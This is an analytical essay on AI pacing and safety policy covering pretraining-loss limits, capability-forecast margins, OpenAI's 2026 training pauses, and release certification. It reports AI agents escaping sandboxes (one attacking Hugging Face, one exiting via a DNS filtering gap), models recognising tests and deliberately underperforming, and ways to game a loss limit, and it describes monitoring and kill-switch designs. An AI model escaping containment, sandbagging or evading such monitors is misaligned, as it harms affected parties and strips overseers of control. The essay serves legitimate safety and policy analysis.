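Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss are equally capable. A large model trained briefly can therefore be as capable as a small one trained for a long time. This makes sense if loss measures how much of the data's structure a model has learned, because two models that have learned the same amount from the same text have probably learned most of the same things.

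The relationship doesn't necessarily hold for models trained on different data. A company can lower its model's loss on computer code by training it on more code and less on other subjects. Patel and Han therefore judged their models by benchmark scores, although these were noisier than loss. Pachocki's limit would apply to companies that use different data, and to models from different years.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so the curve might exaggerate how much they have improved in general. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test data. The best evidence on whether loss on code reflects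 loss on other text comes from open models, whose losses on web text, code and miscellaneous documents correlate strongly.

Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a company that splits the same text into more tokens gets a lower figure without predicting the text any better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose one company's model has a loss of 0.76, and another company's model predicts the same text equally well but splits it into 30% more tokens. The second model's loss is 0.76/1.3, or about 0.58, so it would appear far past a limit of 0.70.

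Evaluators can easily fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens, which makes the two models' results equal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could also build a shared test set without much difficulty. Until someone does, the heights of different companies' curves can't be compared. The curve Anthropic published in December 2026, for example, uses the company's own data and units.

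In the scaling law, loss approaches a floor of irreducible error whose exact value nobody knows. The closer the floor, the larger the share of avoidable loss that a given fall in loss removes. If the floor on OpenAI's test data were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of the proposal's difficulties.

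### What a loss limit lets through

Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study mentioned earlier, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Faisal gives the figures:

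| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is supposed to guarantee that permitted models stay below some level of danger.

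The relationship also seems to have changed within a single company. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's analysis for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers OpenAI's 13 published figures (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A company would need about three years or more to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's window at the old rate, but roughly five or six months at the new one.

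The main capability indices show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the indices kept their old pace while loss fell seven times faster, each unit of loss reduction has recently come with only about a seventh of the earlier gain in measured capability. A loss threshold calibrated on models from 2022 to 2025 would then be badly wrong for 2026 models.

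A loss limit also gives companies a reason to make their models look worse. Suppose a developer trains a base model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step. The probability of each correct token falls to 90% of what it was, and the loss rises by −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then have a measured loss of about 0.785. Once the developer blocks the meaningless token, the model works exactly as before.

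Auditors would probably notice something that crude. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They worry more about ambiguous cases, such as a company that replaces next-token prediction with another training objective for ordinary technical reasons. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game, while Davidmanheim thought it harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both could be right, since benchmark scores are even easier to lower on purpose.

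Companies could also comply honestly with a limit on pretraining and put their effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan considers this the riskier way to make models more capable, because it may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, the limit could hold back capability and still make the permitted models less safe.

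The most basic objection is that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, remarked. Pachocki acknowledges that the capabilities to expect at 0.68 to 0.70 are unknown and that developers may not be testing for them today. The case for stopping there rests on a looser pattern, that earlier falls in loss brought surprises. That pattern may justify caution, but it can't show that a loss of 0.71 is safe or that 0.69 is dangerous.

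Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They believe AI development needs to be slowed now, so having a limit matters more to them than exactly where it is set. Their main reservation is that researchers would keep finding better training methods under the limit. A company that left the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly, so they would also like to restrict research on pretraining methods.

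### How quickly a fixed limit goes stale

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress a loss limit would leave untouched. The study, dated 30 November 2026, covers 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and release dates between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text more recent than anything it had trained on, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

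ECI score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The coefficient that matters for policy is c, the yearly gain in capability among models with equally good pretraining. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (35% to 75%) would continue under a fixed limit. The result hardly changed when Ivanov switched between web text, code and miscellaneous data.

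The formula, which uses loss and date, accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). That figure somewhat overstates how useful the formula would be to regulators, because the models vary enormously in size, and it is easier to distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one than to place a model correctly just above or below a threshold. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not hold for the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

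If the estimate is right, the same loss limit would allow models about 14 points stronger after two years, with a range of roughly 10 to 18. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. A regulator who chose a loss limit that allowed models as capable as GPT-4o would therefore be allowing models close to o1 two years later.

Compare this with the harm from setting the limit slightly wrong at the start. Suppose that a regulator can accept models up to T points stronger than intended, that the initial limit is already too lenient by e points, and that capability at a fixed loss rises by c points a year. The limit then needs revision after

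t = (T − e)/c

years. With T at 5 points, it lasts for the following times:

| Initial error (e) | c = 4.8 points a year | c = 6.9 points a year | c = 9.0 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 months | 8.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 1 point | 10.0 months | 7.0 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 points | 7.5 months | 5.2 months | 4.0 months |

On the central estimate, even a perfectly placed limit lasts less than nine months. Removing a one-point error adds less than two months. A regulator with limited staff would do better to revise a rough limit on schedule than to spend a year perfecting a limit that then stays fixed.

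The schedule can't rely on steady drift, however. In the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), the score rose by 22 points while loss stayed the same. That is more than three times Ivanov's rate, because developers had learned to train models to reason. Every model in Ivanov's sample already used this technique, so the estimate describes the years after such a jump and can't be used to predict the next one. A sensible rule would therefore also include an early review whenever a permitted model scores well above the level expected from its loss.

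Compute thresholds need even more attention, since they miss gains in pretraining efficiency as well as in post-training. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of danger, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a growing number of ordinary models will cross it as training budgets rise, and some European experts have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators have to decide whether the threshold is meant to identify models above a fixed level of danger or simply the most advanced models of the day.

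Existing laws provide some ways to update them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically. Under SB 53, a California state agency must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The year between reviews is longer than most of the intervals in the table.

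Even if a regulator revises a loss limit promptly, it can't undo training that has already happened. To keep capability constant, the regulator would have to prohibit base models that the previous limit allowed, but companies could keep improving the ones they already had. OpenAI did not need a better base model to get from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan therefore wants companies to track loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the finished model's capability would apply to a model like o3, but only after the company had trained it.

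## Deciding whether to start or continue a training run

A developer can test a model at intervals during training, forecast how much it will improve before the next test, and stop training if the forecast comes too close to a level the developer considers dangerous. This requires an upper bound on what the model could do by the next test, with a margin large enough to cover the error in the forecast.

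### How large the margin must be

Suppose that a developer measures hacking skill in points and considers any model above a certain score dangerous. Let b be the number of points the score rises each time the compute doubles, k the number of doublings between checks, and σ the standard deviation of the forecast's error. The score should rise by about bk before the next check. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the score will exceed the forecast by more than 2σ only 2.3% of the time. The developer should therefore stop, or strengthen its safeguards before going on, once the score is within

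margin = bk + 2σ

of the danger level. With b = 3, k = 1 and σ = 4, the margin is 11 points.

The last column of the table shows how much scaling a developer gives up by keeping the margin. It is the factor by which compute would have to grow, at the expected rate of improvement, to take the model from the stopping point to the danger level.

| Checks and forecast error (b = 3) | Margin | Growth in compute from stopping point to danger level |
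|---|---|---|
| A check at every doubling, σ = 4 | 11 points | 13 times |
| A check at every doubling, σ = 2 | 7 points | 5 times |
| Two checks per doubling, σ = 4 | 9.5 points | 9 times |
| A check at every fourfold increase, σ = 4 | 14 points | 25 times |
| No check during an eightfold increase, σ = 4 | 17 points | 51 times |

The bottom row applies to the decision to start. Suppose a developer plans to use eight times the compute of its last model. If it will test only the finished model, the last model must be at least 17 points below the danger level. If it commits to testing at every doubling of compute, 11 points are enough.

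Halving σ reduces the margin by σ points (4 in the example), while halving the interval reduces it by only bk/2 (1.5). More frequent checks probably help somewhat more than this, because forecasts over shorter intervals tend to be more accurate. If errors build up like a series of random steps, halving the interval also divides σ by √2, and the margin in the example falls to about 7.2 points. But testing more often doesn't reduce the part of σ that comes from noisy tests.

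The multiplier of 2 is a choice about risk that follows from the C/L rule. A 2.3% chance of overshooting is acceptable if passing the danger level would be about 44 times as bad as stopping. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, the multiplier rises to 3.1 and the margin to about 15 points. At 100,000 times, the multiplier is 4.3 and the margin is about 20 points. Increasing this ratio more than 2,000-fold therefore adds only 9 points to the margin. The increase is this small only because a normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare.

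### What can make the margin too small

Real forecast errors may not be normally distributed. If the developer knows only that the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the chance of overshooting by 2σ or more could be as high as 20%. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of overshooting by at least z standard deviations to 1/(1 + z²). To keep the chance at or below 2.3% for any such distribution, the developer would need about 6.6σ, for a total margin of 29 points. Most real errors are probably much closer to normal than this worst case, but nobody can confirm that from a handful of training runs.

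The rate of improvement can also change. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would have exceeded the 11-point margin if it had come between two checks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". Checks scheduled only by doublings of compute would miss such improvements, so developers also need checks at fixed times and after any important change in method.

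Tests can understate what a model can do. If better prompts or software tools would raise the measured score by 5 points, the developer should add 5 points to the margin. This is easy when the developer can roughly estimate the gap, but much harder when a model recognises the test and deliberately scores below its ability, because the developer then doesn't know how much to add.

Finally, the formula assumes that the developer can stop the run. If the stopping mechanism fails one time in ten, a wider margin does little to reduce the overall risk below 10%. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that OpenAI's kill switch failed during an incident in September.

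### How accurately developers can forecast capabilities

The size of σ depends on what the developer is forecasting. For single tasks, developers usually predict the loss first and then convert it into a task score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often the second step works. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that closely followed a straight line once the loss had been put through a simple exponential formula.

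The other 28 failed in several ways. On some tasks the scores were only noisy, which a larger σ can cover. On others they got worse with scale or showed no trend. The most worrying pattern for safety is *breakthrough* scaling, in which scores stay low and then rise steeply. A developer who fits a line to the flat part will make the dangerous error of forecasting too low a score just before the jump.

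Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. The trends differed for three of them, even though the studies shared training data and the comparison measured loss on the same text. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer therefore can't rely on a formula from another laboratory, or conclude that no trend exists because none appears among models with similar losses.

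The 39% figure counts good fits and doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a task that departs from a straight line can still be predictable enough for a developer with a wide margin. The tasks were also ordinary benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may yet make such forecasts reliable.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score the tasks. If a model must get ten tokens right in a row to pass, and it gets each one right half the time, it passes about 0.1% of the time. As its accuracy per token rises to 80%, 90% and 95%, its pass rate rises to 11%, 35% and 60%. The skill improves steadily, but someone who watches only the pass rate sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Multiple-choice scores have a different problem. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong answer whose probability has risen even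 more.

Hu and colleagues, citing Schaeffer and others, say that the choice of metric can make sudden gains in ability easier or harder to predict. A developer who tracks the probability a model assigns to each correct token can sometimes anticipate them. But some abilities still appear abruptly on smoother measures.

Newer methods don't assume a particular formula. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs to predict how a model's scores would develop. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecasts the remaining 80%, which makes it well suited to decisions about whether to continue. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped formula, even though the formula was given each model's true future loss.

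If errors are normally distributed, σ is about 1.25 times the average error. The new method would then have a σ of about 2.5 points and need a margin for error of 5, while the formula would have a σ of about 4.5 and need a margin of 9. These figures are based on averages across tasks, and the error on a single task can be very different. The new method's average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, and 5.3 on BoolQ. Under the same assumption, the margin would be little more than 1 point for HellaSwag and about 13 for BoolQ. A developer who worries about hacking therefore needs the σ for hacking tests specifically.

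The network also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, which is close to the intended rate. But a 2σ margin depends on roughly the worst 2% of errors, and the accuracy of the 80% ranges is weak evidence about errors that extreme.

Predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar models. The standard formula's error was about four times as large on other model families, including one with a different kind of architecture, as on new runs of familiar models. If σ rose from 2 on a developer's usual models to 8 after a change of architecture, the 7-point margin would need to be 19 points. The new method lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar models, but Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks and on models with at most 12 billion parameters. Dangerous capabilities usually involve long sequences of actions, which are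 probably harder to forecast.

Van Adrichem and colleagues achieved a median error of 4.3 points on hard benchmarks where small models score near zero, the best result mentioned so far for such benchmarks. If the errors were normally distributed, σ would be about 6.4, and the margin would be about 16 points with b = 3 and a check at every doubling. The standard forecasts, with a median error of 21 points, would need a margin of about 65 points. On a test scored from 0 to 100, a margin that large would rule out most training runs.

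Combining many benchmarks into one index removes much of the noise, but pretraining loss has been a poor predictor of such an index. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, a forecast from loss alone would have put o3 level with GPT-4o, 22 points too low. In 2026, the old relationship between loss and capability would instead have predicted too much progress.

Both misses came from changes in how companies turned pretraining into useful capability. A σ calculated from years without such changes would not have accounted for either miss. An index can also hide a sharp rise in one skill. If it averages 20 equally weighted tests and the score on a hacking test jumps by 40 points, the index rises by only 2.

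### Scoring developers on their own predictions

A developer can learn its own σ by writing down predictions and checking them. Chan proposes a formal version of this, called a *prediction evaluation*, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives Chan's own view. The developer sees the results of one set of tests and has to predict the results of a second set without running it.

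Chan gives the example of a regulator that must approve certain models before release. The developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs. In a monitored room where they can't run the new tests, the developer's staff read a detailed description of each one and predict whether the model will succeed. If the staff are right only about half the time, they don't understand how their results generalise, and the regulator might demand more testing, closer monitoring or a halt to further training.

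A developer shouldn't get much credit for predictions that anyone could make, so Chan suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. Underestimating a dangerous capability usually does more harm than overestimating it, but if a regulator just penalises underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to predict high scores for everything. To prevent this, Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

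The method would be more useful for training runs if developers predicted numerical scores for a later version of the model, because yes-or-no answers can't be used to measure how large the errors are. The number of predictions also matters. Suppose a developer estimates from its past errors that σ is 4. The table shows how large the true σ could plausibly be, and the margin needed to cover it when b = 3 and k = 1.

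| Independent past predictions | Upper limit on σ (95% confidence) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4 | 19.7 points |
| 20 | 5.4 | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 4.5 | 12.1 points |

Going from 5 predictions to 20 saves almost 6 points, more than the developer could save by checking the model continuously. But the predictions have to be independent. If a model turns out better than expected, it will probably beat the forecast on many tests at once, so 100 predictions about one model may be little more informative than a few. A developer that trains two or three leading models a year would take many years to collect 20 independent prediction errors. It can collect them faster from smaller models, but it must then assume that its forecasts are equally accurate for large ones.

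Chan also questions whether a developer that is unsure how its results generalise needs to predict anything, since it could run more tests instead. For a finished model, more testing is often the better use of the developer's time. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so prediction evaluations may be more valuable for decisions about training than for the release decisions in Chan's example.

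### How often companies test during development

The first company policies tied testing to *effective compute*, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase. Soon afterward, OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the company's first draft. In that draft, OpenAI also promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare. It would continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or lower.

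*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that Anthropic's interval might be unsafe because in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A more dangerous ability might therefore appear within a threefold increase, between two checks. The example supports shorter intervals but doesn't show how short they should be. During a fivefold increase, a developer that tests at every doubling would run at least two tests, and one that tests at every fourfold increase would run at least one. With b = 3, the longer interval adds only 3 points to the margin if abilities grow steadily, but b is no longer useful if they can appear all at once.

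Most companies have no firm schedule for testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Seven companies scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing. Anthropic, the only company to set intervals by both time and compute, scored 100%. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

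The margin formula also requires a danger level to measure from, and few policies had one. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds. Many policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". One exception was a threshold that a model would cross if it sped up AI research enough for a generation of progress to take a fifth as long as it did in 2024. That threshold can be checked, but only after someone has observed the faster progress.

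No company made a strong commitment to stop, either. The four highest scores were 50%, and the wording often left room for discretion. For example, xAI wrote that it "may" shut down a system temporarily. The scores measure companies' written promises, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. But if a policy doesn't specify what the company will do when a forecast is bad, the forecast may not affect the decision.

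The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set the size of the margin. They must also estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, which is 0.2% of the compute bill for a $500 million run.

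These rules also apply more clearly to released models than to models in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the European and Californian rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, models the company uses internally that might evade oversight. The decision to continue a run depends mostly on a separate company policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. It requires adequate safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

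### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first had to apply that rule to a leading model in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it would slow development of Astra, an unreleased model, until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

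OpenAI had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, where it could attack well-defended systems by itself without being told how. *OpenAI tightens controls*, a news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI "could not rule out" this level from preliminary tests. That is the right way to use an upper bound. If a model's estimated score is 6 points below the danger level and σ is 4, the model is probably safe, but a developer with a 2σ (8-point) margin should still treat it as dangerous until better tests narrow the range.

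On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which its AI agents had escaped a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the attack.

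During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring. It had previously concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. In the new system, simple classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covers.

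The 30-minute rule requires very little predictive accuracy. Suppose a run uses $500 million of compute over 100 days, so an hour's pause costs about $200,000. If failing to stop a real escape would cost $100 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.2%. Staff should therefore pause even if they think 99% of such alerts are false. A pause is justified at such low odds because it is cheap and easy to reverse, but cancelling the whole run on the same evidence would usually be a mistake.

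OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold so that it could first train smaller models, see how they behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This approach depends on behaviour carrying over from small runs to large ones, which it did not reliably do in the emergent misalignment experiments. Good results from the small runs would therefore be a weaker reason to start the large run than bad results would be to delay it.

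### The second pause and safety cases for training

OpenAI had resumed work expecting its new defences, including stronger sandboxes, to contain its models, but this prediction failed within about five weeks of the August announcement. TechSpot reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

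On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a run may go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as those technologies, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. (A safety case for release has to cover many more situations.)

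In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes what the documentation should cover. The first part covers alignment. The team must look for training environments that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. The second part covers containment, including constant attempts to break the sandbox and records that nobody can alter. The third part covers monitoring. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

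Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every run that relies on that argument.

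Letting each leader veto a training run means that fewer flawed runs go ahead, but more sound ones are blocked. Suppose that three leaders review each case, and that each would miss a serious flaw 30% of the time and wrongly reject a sound case 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a serious flaw only 2.7% of the time, but they will block 27% of the sound runs. Individual vetoes are worthwhile when a bad run would do much more harm than a delay. In practice, the leaders' mistakes won't be independent, since they all read the same documents. The dissenting report helps most when its writer has gathered new evidence rather than only rereading the training team's evidence.

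Containment depends on a forecast of how capable the model will become, though none of the three parts is such a forecast. A sandbox that holds today's model may not hold the one that comes out of the run, so its designers need an upper bound on how well the model could hack by the next check. OpenAI has dealt with this partly by using its strongest models to attack its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists findings that include ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. Finding these flaws before another training run did was useful, but the attackers were existing models, so a failure to break out would give little assurance about a model several doublings of compute later.

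OpenAI has also improved its ability to stop training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out its safeguards from training to release. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, the model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If staff first spend an hour receiving and investigating an alert, as the August rules allowed, the faster stop barely shortens the total time. The automatic stop is more valuable because it doesn't require a human decision.

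### Predictions or incidents?

OpenAI's four decisions in August and September rested on different kinds of evidence.

| Decision | What prompted it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the development of Astra | Preliminary tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Measurement of an existing model |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Incident and measurement |
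| Holding back the largest planned run | Concern about how a more capable model would behave | Prediction |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | A model's escape from a restricted environment | Incident |

The September pause required no forecast. Only the hold on the largest run was mainly a response to something that had not happened yet. OpenAI's concern about the next model still came partly from what it had already measured, since it wrote that signals from its upcoming models had shown the need for a broader approach.

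Stopping after an incident doesn't require an estimate of σ, and an escape is much harder to dismiss than a line on a graph. The method works when the first failure is noticeable and does limited damage. OpenAI's two escapes met both conditions, at least well enough for the company to investigate and change its defences. The method would fail if a model hid its access to the internet or did irreversible harm the first time it got out.

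To base its decision on prediction, OpenAI would have to state, before a run begins, the score it expects at each check, the usual error in such forecasts and the score at which it would stop. The August announcement contains none of these figures. Outsiders can see that the company was willing to stop, but they can't tell how far the run was from the danger level at that point.

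## Certifying that a model is safe to release

Certifying a model as safe to release requires more accurate predictions than any other decision about AI models, because the developer has to establish an upper limit on how often severe failures will happen over an enormous number of uses. During training, the developer can keep the model in a closed environment and stop the run if something goes wrong. After release, millions of people use the model in ways the developer didn't choose, and some of them try to make it cause harm.

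### How rare severe failures must be

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as withholding the model. By the C/L rule, the developer should release the model only if the chance of a catastrophe over its lifetime is below 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a billion times a day for 1,000 days, they will use it a trillion times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the chance per use, so the chance per use must be below 1 in 10¹⁵.

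Most of those uses could never cause a catastrophe, because people mainly ask for things like recipes and help with spreadsheets. If only one use in a million offers a real opportunity for catastrophe, the developer can accept a risk of 1 in a billion for each of those dangerous uses, but has to know which ones they are.

Companies rarely put a number on the risk they would accept. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader could take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. In the example above, the developer should release the model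 if the risk is 1 in 100,000 but not if it is 1 in 100.

Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit for AI would let a regulator see whether it agrees with a company about acceptable risk, but only if someone could check whether a model meets the limit.

### The rule of three

The obvious check is to test the model many times and see whether it ever fails. Suppose that each of n independent tests has the same probability p of a failure. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

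(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working recipes for a nerve agent.

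Greater confidence is fairly cheap. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9. A single failure during testing raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs 58% more tests to make the same claim. (Kaur's figures, given earlier, were about three times as high as the rule of three because the regulator in that example wanted stronger evidence and had to tell an unacceptable rate from one half as high.)

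Testing becomes impractical only when the required failure rate is extremely low. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10¹⁵ uses would take 3 × 10¹⁵ tests without a failure, or about 95 years at a million tests a second.

### What software engineers learned about testing

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants had to confirm very low failure rates long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm the failure rates that safety-critical software needs. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000.

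Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way around the problem, having separate teams write versions of a program and choosing the output by vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only once in 100 million uses. But engineers have to show that the failures are independent, and testing that directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson had already found in a 1986 experiment that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

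Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Imagine an evaluator who starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values of p as equally likely. After n clean tests, the evaluator should consider each value of p likely in proportion to e^(−np). Averaging the chance of surviving m further uses over those values gives

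chance of no failure in the next m uses = n/(n + m)

Even a long record without failures gives only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. To be 99.9% confident that a million future uses will produce no failures, an evaluator would need 999 million tests without one. Any confidence beyond what testing provides has to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Aircraft engineers can sometimes keep a critical program simple enough to analyse completely, but nobody can yet do this with a large neural network.

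AI developers have an advantage because they can run millions of copies of a model in parallel. But all of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and running more copies doesn't make the tests more realistic.

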